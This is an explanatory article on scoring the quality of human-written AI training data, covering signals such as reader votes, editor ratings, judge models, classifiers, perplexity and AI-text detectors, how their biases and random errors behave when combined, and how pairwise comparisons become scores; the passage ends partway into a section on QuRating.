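# Combining noisy signals to score the quality of human-written AI training data

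## What a quality score is and why its inputs are noisy

A quality score is a single number that represents how good a text is. People who assemble training data for language models (AI systems that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in very large collections of writing) use these scores to decide which texts a model learns from. They can almost never measure quality directly, so they rely on signals, which are measurable indicators that probably vary with a text's quality, such as a vote count, an editor's rating, or the output of a classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes). They then have to combine several imperfect signals into one number and judge how far to trust it.

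Suppose someone has 10,000 short stories by human writers, all from a website where readers can vote. Each story comes with its vote count, a rating from 1 to 5 by an editor, and a rating from 1 to 10 by a judge model, which is a language model asked to rate texts. Story A has 412 votes, a 3 from the editor and an 8 from the judge model. Story B has 37 votes, a 5 and a 6. We can't tell from these six numbers which story is better. Story A is 1,900 words long and was posted on a Sunday evening, when the site is busy, while story B is 600 words long and was posted at four in the morning. Some of A's lead is probably due to traffic and some may be due to length, but nobody can work out how much from these numbers.

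Real collections look much like this invented one. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories and their votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer a prompt with a short piece of fiction. It compares two stories only when the one with more votes was posted later, so extra time to collect votes can't explain its lead. The story with more votes was still the longer one in 65.25% of the pairs. Readers may reward length for its own sake, or the forum's better writers may write longer stories, and vote counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

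### What people use the score for

Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, write the task compactly. Each text has *m* separate scores, and the job is to find a function *F* that turns them into one:

Q = F(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₘ)

*F* may be a plain average, a weighted sum or a function learned from data. The right choice depends on how the score will be used.

Developers often use a quality score to filter text for pretraining, a model's first training on large amounts of text. They rank the texts by score, keep the top fraction and discard the rest. That fraction can be tiny. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the recipe behind DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered web collection, to a sample of raw web text, and 2.1% of the sample was left. At full scale nobody reads the texts, and a wrong score for any one text matters little as long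 as the texts kept are better on the whole than those discarded.

Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of training that follows pretraining and uses examples of the behaviour a developer wants. The datasets are far smaller, so each badly chosen example has more effect. One selection method, AlpaGasus, keeps the examples that a language model rates highest. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) compares it with random selection, selection by length and selection by several other scores.

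A score can also label which of two texts is better. Such labels train a reward model, a model that learns from preferences to give any text a score of its own. Fein and colleagues made 43,827 training pairs this way, from votes alone. Only the difference between two scores counts here. If the editor is stingy and marks every story one point too low, no label changes, whereas if she marks down only ghost stories, many labels may. (The general stinginess would hurt someone who keeps every story above a fixed mark.)

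### Better by what standard

All three uses depend on a definite meaning of "better". A score needs a criterion, which is the thing it should predict, and people who talk about the quality of training text have at least three different criteria in mind.

For stories, the natural definition of quality is how good people judge them to be, but those judgments take different forms. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, from fiction to software, and sorted them into community votes, gatekeepers' decisions to accept or reject, and experts' picks from a pool. Story A would do well in a community vote, while Story B might do better with a magazine.

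A different criterion is usefulness for training, by which a text is good if a model performs better after training on it, whatever a reader would think of the prose. Usefulness depends on the model as well as the text. Mohri and colleagues trained models of several sizes on unfiltered web text and on five filtered versions of it. For models with 330 million parameters (adjustable numbers) or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave the best predictions. For their smallest model, with 15 million, it appeared that the unfiltered text would never overtake four of the five filtered versions. Usefulness also depends on what else is in the training set. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, found that choosing fine-tuning examples by how difficult they are for the model often did no better than choosing at random. They attribute this to coverage, because the difficult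 examples are concentrated in one part of the data. Even an excellent story may teach a model very little if the set already contains many like it.

The last criterion is resemblance to a trusted reference set, which is appealing mainly because it needs few resources. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Someone picks a small collection of documents they trust, and a program converts these and an equal number of ordinary web documents into lists of numbers. A classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart. The quality score is the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely a new document is to belong to the trusted group.

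A score built for one of these criteria may not work for another. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter of this type that OpenAI had used for its language model GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books and popular web pages as the reference. The filter scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below Pulitzer-winning fiction and non-fiction, and also below fan fiction, so it would be a poor way to select for literary merit.

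Resemblance to a reference set is also an imperfect measure of how useful a text is for training. Nait Saada and colleagues built a reference set large enough to train on directly, then used a classifier to pick the 1% of web text that scored highest against it. A model trained on the reference set reached 50.1% accuracy on a later test, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on the classifier's picks. If usefulness depended only on resemblance, training on the reference set should have produced the better model. Their explanation is that the classifier's score depends on how common a kind of text is in the reference set relative to how common it is on the web, so a high score partly means that a text is unlike most of the web. Text that is good by human standards isn't necessarily more useful for training either. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) got little improvement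 on practical tasks from selecting web text for its writing style.

### The measurement model

Whichever criterion one chooses, the quantity of interest is out of sight and only the signals are on the table. The usual name for the unseen quantity is latent quality. A short equation relates it to what one can see. For story *i* and signal *j*,

xᵢⱼ = λⱼqᵢ + bᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

A signal equals a loading times latent quality, plus bias, plus random error. Latent quality, *q*, is a property of the story and is the same in every signal. Each signal has its own loading, *λ*, which is how much the signal changes when quality rises by one unit. An attentive editor's ratings have a high loading. The day of the week a story appeared has a loading of about zero, and the number of spelling mistakes presumably has a negative loading.

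The other two terms are both errors. Bias varies with something other than quality, such as length, genre or the hour of posting. Random error varies unpredictably from one scoring to the next, perhaps because the editor was tired, or because the judge model, which picks its words partly by chance, returned a 7 where a second run would have returned an 8.

The equation is a simple case of what social scientists call a latent factor model. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, several measurements of one thing should have something in common despite their separate errors, and what they have in common is evidence about that thing. The model assumes that quality is one number per story, although a story can have a good plot and bad sentences. It also doesn't specify whether personal taste counts as quality or noise. Spangher and colleagues,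 in a similar equation, put noise and personal preference into the same final term. That is reasonable if quality means what readers in general admire, because one reader's hatred of second-person narration tends to average out across many readers. But for someone choosing stories for that one reader, the hatred would be part of the quality to be measured.

### What averaging removes

The case for collecting more than one rating is arithmetic. Suppose *n* ratings sit on the same scale, each has a loading of 1, and their random errors are independent with the same variance σ² (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the *n* errors has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides its variance by n². What remains is

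nσ² / n² = σ² / n

Averaging four ratings cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single rating's, which halves the typical error. Averaging sixteen halves it again. Each further halving takes four times as many ratings, but in principle enough ratings can make the random error as small as one likes.

Now suppose every rating also contains the same bias *b*, say because all the raters rate long stories a little too highly. The sum contains *nb*, and the average contains *nb/n*, which is *b*, so averaging does not reduce the bias. A thousand such raters would give a very precise estimate of quality plus *b*.

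Disagreements among raters don't reveal a bias that all of them share. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a method for evaluation with several judge models, defines each judge's bias as its distance from the panel's average, and acknowledges that this hides any bias the whole panel shares. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) adds that judge models do share errors, for instance through a common preference for wordy answers, so averaging their scores may help little.

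The best reason for mixing different kinds of signal is that their biases differ, and differing biases partly cancel in an average, much as random errors do. For example, votes depend on the hour of posting, which doesn't affect the editor's rating, and the editor may dislike ghost stories that voters enjoy. Asking the same judge model again doesn't reduce its biases.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) compares repeating a rating with varying the model and the wording of the instructions, using simulated data in which the right answer is known. In the simulation, three models rate 120 short requests by learners of English, five times under each of four wordings. A single model with a single wording looks reliable when it is only repeated, because its five runs agree at between .91 and .94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a single rating scores only .74 on a coefficient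 that also counts differences between models and wordings as error. Five runs of the same set-up raise the coefficient to .78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raise it to .88 and cost less.

Kishore had also built a length bias into all three models, and averaging over every model and wording did not remove it. For each standard deviation of extra length, the averaged ratings still rose by 0.23 points relative to human ratings on the same 0-to-5 scale. The averaged ratings also correlated at .88 with the human average, well above the usual benchmark, and Kishore found the bias only by checking for length specifically.

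### Reliability and validity

Testing theory separates these problems with two terms, reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variance that would stay the same if the measurement were repeated. Validity is how well the measurement tracks the criterion rather than something else. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes in its account of judge models that random error reduces reliability and bias reduces validity.

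The averaging example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose latent quality has variance 1, the random error of one rating has variance 1, and the shared length bias has variance 0.25, with length unrelated to quality.

| Ratings averaged | Variance of random error | Variance of shared bias | Reliability | Correlation with latent quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | .56 | .67 |
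| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | .83 | .82 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.25 | .95 | .87 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | .99 | .89 |

As the same raters add more ratings, reliability approaches 1, because their bias is perfectly repeatable and so raises reliability. But the correlation with quality levels off just below .90, however many ratings they add.

The rebuilt GPT-3 filter is reliable but has almost no validity. It is a fixed formula, so it gives the same essay the same score every time. When Gururangan and colleagues ran it on 12,100 essays from an English-language examination, the correlation between its scores and the examiners' marks was 0.12. The question an essay answered predicted its filter score far better than the examiners' mark did, and essays about advertising scored especially high.

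The opposite case is a single rating from a reader picked at random. Suppose these readers share no bias but are so inconsistent that one rating has a reliability of only .20. The rating is valid in the sense that only quality affects it systematically, but it is a poor guide to any one story because a measurement's correlation with quality cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, here about .45. Paying for more ratings can fix this. The average of 20 such ratings has a reliability of .83 and correlates with quality at .91, which is higher than the correlation for the hundred biased raters in the table.

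People check reliability far more often than validity because checking it requires no outside standard. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most of them calculated agreement between raters, and several said that high agreement does not show that the labels are correct. They still felt they had to reach high agreement because other people would not accept their data otherwise.

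The work therefore begins with choosing signals whose biases differ and correcting the biases that can be identified. The next steps are to collect ratings, measure how well they agree, and combine the signals using weights that are fixed in advance, estimated from the signals themselves, or learned from an outcome. The last steps are to select texts and test the selection against the criterion. Only this test can expose a bias that all the signals share.

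## Choosing the signals and correcting their known biases

Signals range from a word count, which takes almost no effort to compute, to a prize, which reflects months of work by a jury. Signals computed in similar ways tend to have similar errors, so it is usually better to use one or two signals of each of several kinds than five of the same kind.

### Counting and predicting words

Surface statistics are numbers that a short program can compute from a text, such as its length, its spelling mistakes or the share of its lines that end in punctuation. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists rules that most web collections use in some form. They keep a line only if it ends with a punctuation mark and has at least five words. They remove a page if it has fewer than three sentences or contains a word from a list of bad words. These rules are good at finding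 menus, spam and placeholder text, but they also remove literary writing. The line of dialogue "No." fails the five-word rule, and an unpunctuated poem would lose nearly every line.

Surface statistics are also poor at separating good stories from middling ones. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from their Reddit collection and found grammatical errors and incoherence in a few of the lower-voted stories, but these faults did not generally explain why a story received fewer votes.

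Seo and colleagues propose a subtler filter based on how often each token (a word or piece of a word) occurs in the whole collection. For each document, they compute the average of the logarithms of these frequencies and the standard deviation of the frequencies. Ordinary prose mixes very common words such as "the" with rarer ones in a fairly steady proportion, so a document far from the median on either measure is probably a bare list of nouns, a run of line breaks or a scrap of another language. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the half of a web collection that this filter kept. It averaged 9.2 on 20 tests, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100, compared with 5.8 for a model trained on a random half.

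The filter detects broken text but not dull text, and it can wrongly flag passages with unusual vocabulary. Seo and colleagues inserted made-up rare terms into ordinary passages of 512 tokens. With seven insertions, 98% of the passages stayed within the filter's bounds, but with nine, only 67% did. Real articles rarely name their topic that often, but a fantasy story might repeat its invented names that much.

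Perplexity measures how predictable a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

PPL = [p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁ … x_N₋₁)]^(−1/N)

Perplexity is based on the probability that a language model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Very high values often mean gibberish and very low ones often mean boilerplate, so the usual filter discards text at both extremes.

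Perplexity depends on word order, so it catches some fluent-looking nonsense that word frequencies miss. But repetition is easy for a model to predict, so repetitive junk may get an acceptable value. Perplexity is also unreliable on kinds of text that were rare in the model's training data. In the same experiment, filtering by perplexity raised the average score to 8.2 but lowered the score on symbolic problems from 13.2 to 7.9, probably because the filter removed much of the code and mathematics. The perplexity filter took 216 hours of GPU time, while the frequency filter took 15 minutes.

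A more basic problem is that perplexity doesn't consistently rise or fall with literary merit. Low perplexity can come from a cliché or a good plain sentence, and high perplexity from a typing error or a fresh metaphor. Ranking stories by perplexity would therefore make little sense, though it may still help remove text that isn't a story.

### Resemblance to a trusted set

The cheapest way to measure resemblance is to compare vocabulary. A method called DSIR, as Seo and colleagues describe it, splits each document into single words and adjacent pairs, so that "Alice is eating" gives "Alice", "is", "eating", "Alice is" and "is eating". These pieces are n-grams. A hash function, which turns any string into a number within a fixed range, assigns each n-gram to one of 10,000 buckets. The document's score then depends on which buckets it fills:

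log w(d) = Σⱼ dⱼ · log(rⱼ / sⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the number of the document's n-grams in bucket *j*, rⱼ is that bucket's share of the reference set, and sⱼ is its share of the raw web text. A document scores well if it uses words and phrases that are more common in the reference set than on the web. The score reflects topic and vocabulary but almost nothing about structure, so shuffling the sentences of a story would barely change it. The sum also grows with the number of n-grams, so long documents get more extreme scores unless one divides by length or cuts the documents into equal blocks.

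A fastText classifier is a small, very fast model that learns weights for words and short phrases from examples of high- and low-quality text. Seo and colleagues trained one on the same examples as DCLM, the web-filtering project behind DCLM-Baseline. The "low-quality" examples were ordinary web text that had already passed some filters, and the "high-quality" ones came from two collections made up mainly of questions and answers. When they read the texts with the most extreme scores, they found that many with a 0% probability of being high quality were well-formed and resembled news articles, including a list of beauty and fashion companies' donations during the Covid pandemic. Many of the texts scored at 100% were meaningless noise that looked like code, including the top-ranked text.

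Seo and colleagues suggest two causes. News is common on the web but largely absent from collections of questions and answers, so the classifier may have learned to treat news style as a sign of low quality. One of the "high-quality" collections also contains a lot of code and mathematics, and such a small model can recognise what symbols look like without being able to tell whether they make sense. Seo and colleagues were promoting a rival filter, and they give examples rather than a failure rate, but the examples do show that a probability near 0 or 1 from such a classifier is not a confident judgement of quality.

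The same kind of classifier does help on average. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) used DCLM's fastText scores to select web text for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model averaged 42.3% accuracy on 23 tasks, compared with 39.8% when the text was selected at random. A signal can therefore improve a large collection even if its scores for some texts are absurd. Anyone who uses one should first read a few dozen of the highest- and lowest-scoring texts, which takes an afternoon.

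### Small classifiers that imitate a large model

A large language model can rate a page against written instructions, but running it on billions of pages costs too much. The usual solution is to have it rate a sample and train a small model to predict its ratings. The best-known case is FineWeb-Edu, a web collection that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They had the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Each page also went through a small language model that turned it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They fitted a regression from embeddings to ratings, ran it over the full collection, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. (QuRating starts from a large model's comparisons between pairs of texts instead.)

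Training on so many ratings averages out much of the large model's random error but none of its bias. If the large model overrates pages with tidy headings, the small one will too. The small model also adds its own errors where the embedding leaves out something that affected the rating.

The rubric matters just as much. Penedo and colleagues asked about material suitable for primary and middle schools, partly to stop the large model from favouring highly technical pages. A superb ghost story has little to teach a school class, so it would correctly get a low score under this rubric, but that score wouldn't help someone who wants good fiction. Using the method for stories would require new instructions and new ratings, and even then it would work only as far as a large model can judge stories.

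### Links between web pages

Search engines have long treated links as a kind of endorsement, and the same idea might work for training data. Badoni and colleagues tested it on a map of the web with 13.9 million hosts (a host is roughly a website) and 439.6 million links. One of their measures, betweenness centrality, takes the shortest routes of links between each pair of hosts and adds up, across all pairs, the share of those routes that pass through a given host. Each page gets its host's score.

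Choosing pages from the hosts that score highest on a measure close to PageRank, Google's original ranking method, gave an average of 39.6%, compared with 39.8% for random selection. An equal mixture of the most and least central hosts, measured by betweenness, averaged 41.4%. When Badoni and colleagues also used the fastText score within each half, the average rose to 43.8%, compared with 42.3% for the fastText score alone. The gain came from including both ends of the scale, so links add information about variety more than quality. With a smaller model of 412 million parameters, the mixture beat random selection by only 0.1 points.

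Links are nearly useless for choosing stories. Facebook has the highest betweenness among the hosts that Badoni and colleagues list, while a site of personal creative writing is among the lowest. And if all 10,000 stories come from one website, as in the previous section's example, they all get the same link score.

### Judgments people have already made

Votes, editors' picks, prizes and sales all record human decisions about a text, and they are available without paying raters. Each also reflects the circumstances of the decision. An editor may turn down a good ghost story because the magazine has just run one. A book's sales depend on its price, its marketing and the fame of its author.

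Prizes are probably the most careful of these judgments, but they cover very few texts. Of the 11,613 academic papers in one part of CreativePreferences, the collection that Spangher and colleagues assembled, 960 had won a best-paper award. An award does not rank the texts that didn't win, and the jury may never have considered many of them. It is therefore safer to count a prize in a text's favor than to count the lack of one against it.

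Votes are much more plentiful, and LitBench is the most detailed attempt to clean them up for fiction. Fein and colleagues began with stories from r/WritingPrompts, which holds over a million. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes, because small counts are noisy, along with those under 50 words or over 2,048 tokens. They then paired stories that answered the same prompt, and applied three rules to the pairs:

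- The winner's lead had to be at least 25% of its own vote count. Against a story with 10 votes, a winner needed at least 14.
- The winner had to be the later post, as the previous section explained.
- Longer stories could not win more often than shorter ones. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until the distribution was symmetrical.

This left 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards and a much larger training set from earlier years. The timing rule corrects for how many hours a story was visible, but not for how busy those hours were. Story A from the previous section, posted on a Sunday evening, could still beat an earlier story from a quiet night just because the site had more traffic.

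To test whether the rules mattered, Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on larger datasets built with fewer rules, one of 395,000 pairs and one of 1.03 million. Without the timing rule, agreement with the votes in the test pairs levelled off at 65%. Without the length rule, it levelled off at 70%, and the model picked the longer story in most cases. Both results were worse than with the full set of rules, despite the extra data. The comparison somewhat favours the cleaned data, because the test pairs follow the same rules, so a learned preference for longer stories doesn't help a model there.

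### How well models predict the votes

Fein and colleagues gave judge models both stories in a pair, in both orders, and asked which was better. They also trained reward models on the training pairs. The most successful type gives each story a score *r* separately, and training minimises

−log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's.

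The judge models in LitBench date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report newer results on the same test, where guessing would score 50%, in *EnGRICH*. They tested several reward models with publicly available weights and trained some of their own on 60,000 preference pairs. These included pairs from LitBench's training set, but also covered code, mathematics, safety and general assistance.

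| Model | How it was used | Agreement with votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Reward model trained on LitBench | 78% | Fein and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge model | 73% | Fein and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge model | 71% | Fein and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge model | 70% | Fein and colleagues |
| UltraRM-13B | General reward model | 70% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 12B | Reward model trained on the mixture | 70% | Li and colleagues |
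| Gemma 3 12B | Judge model | 67% | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Judge model | 58% | Fein and colleagues |
| CE-RM-4B | General reward model | 57% | Li and colleagues |

The newer reward models all fall short of the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached by training on these votes alone. But none of them is a leading 2026 model, so the table doesn't show how well the best current judge models would do. There is also no figure for human readers on the same pairs, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining 22% comes from noise in the votes and how much from the model.

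Asking a model to explain itself first did not help. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing reached only 72% to 74%.

Predicting votes is useful only if votes reflect something that other readers also value. Fein and colleagues tested this with new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 64 for each of 40 prompts. They used their reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers in the US and UK compared the two. In the published version of the paper, the workers preferred the story rated best 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin between the best and worst of 64 stories, though these AI-written stories may have been more alike than the Reddit stories are.

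Votes also reflect the taste of one forum, r/WritingPrompts, where the winning stories often had a twist or a joke. In a separate analysis, a simple model using only interpretable features, such as introspection, emotional resonance and shifts of tone, predicted 61.2% of the votes. This suggests that the votes depend to a fair extent on the writing, as judged by that forum's taste.

### Three ways to remove a bias

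Length shows what is at stake in a correction. Suppose the votes for a story, on a logarithmic scale, follow

x = q + βL + e

where *q* is quality, *L* is length relative to the average, and *e* is random error. Suppose also that better writers tend to write longer stories, so that q = γL + u, where *u* is the part of quality unrelated to length. Only βL is bias, while γL is real quality that happens to come with length.

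**Matching** means comparing only texts that are alike in the biasing feature. Between two 900-word stories, both length terms cancel, so the difference in votes is the difference in quality plus random error. No real difference in quality is lost, but matching can't compare a 900-word story with a 1,900-word one. Stratifying applies the same idea to a whole collection by sorting stories into bands of similar length and ranking each story within its band. Anyone who then merges the bands by taking the top tenth of each assumes that the bands are equally good on average. If longer stories really are better, that assumption discards γL.

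LitBench keeps pairs of unequal length and ensures only that length doesn't predict the winner overall, so a story that won because it was long may still be in the dataset with its label unchanged. WritingPreferenceBench, another test of writing preferences, is stricter. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the two texts in each pair have similar length, correct grammar and accurate facts, and professional evaluators then rate them for creativity, style and emotional resonance. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), judge models averaged only 53.9% on this test and reward models 58.2%, although the best reward model reached 81.8% on the English pairs. Matching removes easy cues such as length and grammar, which may explain some of the gap between these averages and the LitBench results, but it is probably not the whole explanation because the texts are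 AI-written and the raters are different.

**Stripping the cue** means hiding it from the rater, for example by removing the author's name, the vote count and the formatting before an editor or judge model reads a story. This is the cleanest correction for anything that isn't part of the writing, because it prevents the bias, so there is no need to estimate it. It can't correct votes that people have already cast.

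Hiding a cue works badly when the cue is part of the text. Cutting every story to its first 500 words would make the lengths equal, but the ratings would then measure only openings, and many of the Reddit stories won because of their endings. Having a model rewrite every story in a uniform style would remove the bias from style, but raters could no longer give credit for good style. Even when a label is hidden, the text may still reveal what the label stood for. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), neither the human raters nor the judge model knew which stories were AI-written, but the judge model still favoured those stories and the humans did not.

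**Regressing the cue out** means estimating how much the signal changes with the cue and subtracting that amount. Story A had 412 votes and 1,900 words, while story B had 37 votes and 600 words. Suppose a regression over the whole collection finds that each doubling of length goes with 50% more votes. Story A is 3.2 times as long, or 1.66 doublings, so we would expect it to get about twice as many votes from length alone (1.5 to the power 1.66 is 1.96). Correcting for length reduces its lead from eleven to one to nearly six to one. Adding the hour of posting to the regression as a second variable could correct for that too.

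This uses every story and allows comparisons across lengths. But the regression's slope is β + γ, not β, so the residual is u + e. The correction removes the real quality that comes with length along with the bias, so it will undervalue long stories if they really are better. Estimating β alone requires a measure of quality that length doesn't bias. For example, an editor could rate a few hundred stories. With the votes and her ratings on the same scale, regressing their difference on length would then give the bias. Kishore's check for length bias in the previous section compared model ratings with human ones in this way. The method fails if length also biases the editor's ratings.

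The variables a regression holds fixed also change what it measures. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tests whether judge models prefer predictable stories by regressing each judge's choices on how surprising the text is to another model. One version measures whether the judge picks the more predictable story as the more creative. Another controls for which story the judge rates as better, so it measures only the preference for predictable stories that this rating doesn't explain. If the judge rates predictable stories as better, the first version will show a preference that the second may not.

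### Checking that a person wrote the text

A collection of human writing needs an authorship check before scoring, because authorship and quality are different properties whose relationship has changed over time. In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020) scored web pages with detectors of machine-written text. One detector's scores correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of language quality, compared with 0.45 for a classifier trained to find spam. At the time, text that looked machine-written was usually incoherent, so a detector could also serve as a quality signal.

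That no longer holds, and current judge models may even err in the opposite direction. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested a common method of scoring stories with a language model. The method picked the story that people preferred in 94% of pairs where both were AI-written, but in only 54% of pairs with one human and one AI-written story. If a judge model favours AI-written stories, selecting the top-ranked stories will increase their share of the data. For example, if 500 of 10,000 stories are AI-written, keeping the top 1,000 could raise that share from 5% to 50%.

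It is better to set a threshold for the detector's output, exclude or inspect any story that exceeds it, and score the rest without reference to the detector. If the output were instead a term in the quality score, an AI-written story with a high enough rating would still get in, and a human story in a plain, regular style would lose points for resembling AI writing, regardless of its merit.

AI detectors can flag human writing or miss AI writing, and both errors matter here. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of several genres and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and one, Pangram, had near-zero rates of both errors. It was the only one that could keep false alarms to 1 in 200 human texts without missing much more AI writing. At that rate, screening a collection of 9,500 human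 and 500 AI-written stories would wrongly remove about 48 human stories. At a 5% rate, it would remove 475, nearly as many as the AI-written stories it was meant to find.

These rates may not carry over to newer language models or to an unusual kind of fiction. The date of a story is often better evidence than a detector. Nearly all of LitBench's training stories appeared between 2014 and 2022, before AI-written fiction was common. Its test stories all date from after 2 January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the filters that Fein and colleagues describe include no check of authorship. Old stories are also useful for testing a detector. People almost certainly wrote all the stories posted on the same website before 2020, so if a detector is run on a few thousand of them, the share it flags is its false-alarm rate for that kind of writing.

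## Collecting ratings and measuring agreement

Votes and prizes record decisions that people made for their own reasons. Someone who pays for new ratings can choose the raters, hide the authors' names and decide what to ask. A rater can score each story, say from 1 to 5, or read two stories and pick the better one.

### Marks or comparisons

Marks are easy to average, but raters use scales differently. A lenient editor may give a 4 where a stricter one gives a 3. A rater's own standard can also drift over weeks of work. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, measured drift by having crowd workers mark English words and short phrases on a nine-point scale from very negative to very positive. The workers saw 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. Their second mark differed from their first in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points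 on average, and changes were more common after longer gaps. The merit of a story is presumably harder to mark consistently than the sentiment of a word or short phrase.

Asking an editor which of two stories is better removes the effect of the editor's leniency, but not of biases such as a dislike of ghost stories. Drift in the editor's standards also matters less, since the editor judges both stories on the same afternoon. But comparisons don't measure absolute quality. If an editor picks the better of two bad stories, there is no record that both were bad, so anyone who wants to discard everything below a minimum standard also needs some individual scores.

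Raters seem to agree more when they compare items than when they score them. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged computer-generated gestures, and their agreement was 0.77 with comparisons and 0.62 with scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Comparisons also took about six seconds less per page. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparisons were also faster and more consistent.

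Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested best–worst scaling on a set of terms, showing raters four at a time and asking them to pick the best and the worst. These two answers settle the order of five of the six pairs. A term's score is the percentage of times raters picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst. To check reliability, they split the judgments randomly in half, scored the terms from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. Rating scales reached a correlation of .95 with ten ratings per term in each half, while best–worst scaling reached .95 with only three judgments per term.

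That saving may disappear with stories. Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted a judgment on four terms as one judgment, which is reasonable for words that take a second to read. But with three judgments per term and four terms in each judgment, each term appeared 12 times, compared with ten times for the marks. Most of the work in judging stories is reading them, so best–worst scaling might take slightly more work than marks for the same reliability.

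The number of possible pairs also grows quickly. As *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) notes, a rater who compares every pair of *n* texts makes n(n−1)/2 comparisons. For 10,000 stories that is almost 50 million, so in practice raters compare a small share of the pairs and a statistical model infers the results of the others.

### From comparisons to scores

Counting wins is unfair if some stories faced stronger opponents than others. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score *s* and relates the scores to the chance of winning:

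P(A beats B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = σ(s_A − s_B)

Here σ is the logistic function. Training the LitBench reward models uses the same formula, with a neural network producing the scores. Only differences between scores matter, so one can set any one score to 0. A program then finds the scores that make the observed results most probable.

Suppose raters compare story A with story B 15 times and prefer A 10 times. They also compare B with story C 15 times and prefer B 10 times, but they never compare A with C. The odds of A beating B are 2 to 1, so their scores must differ by log 2, or 0.69. The scores of B and C differ by the same amount. If we set C's score to 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39. The model then predicts that the odds of A beating C are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

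The prediction depends on one number per story being enough. Suppose the raters then compare A with C 15 times and C wins 9. Now A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. This might happen if some raters care most about plot and others about sentences. The best-fitting scores are now almost equal and give A only a 52% chance of beating B, although A won two-thirds of their comparisons. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the stories were equally good and miss the raters' preferences.

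A story that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score always makes the results more probable. In one of the exercises that *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) re-analysed, 8 of 150 exam essays had won or lost every comparison. Possible remedies are to pull all scores slightly towards the average or to collect more comparisons for such texts.

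Adaptive pairing makes scores look more reliable than they are. It chooses each new pair from texts whose scores are already close, since those results are the least predictable. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, re-analysed 101 sets of comparisons. Among the sets with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, the average reliability estimate was .92 with adaptive pairing and .85 without. Random pairing is safer if anyone will rely on the reliability estimate.

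Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, estimated from 49 assessments that a reliability of .70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per text and .90 takes 26 to 37. Because each comparison counts for both texts, raters scoring 10,000 stories would have to make 50,000 to 70,000 comparisons to reach .70 and 130,000 to 185,000 to reach .90.

### QuRating

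Few projects can pay people for that many comparisons, but a judge model can make them cheaply. In QuRating, Wettig and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to compare web texts on four criteria: which text had the more polished and beautiful writing style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which required more expertise to understand.

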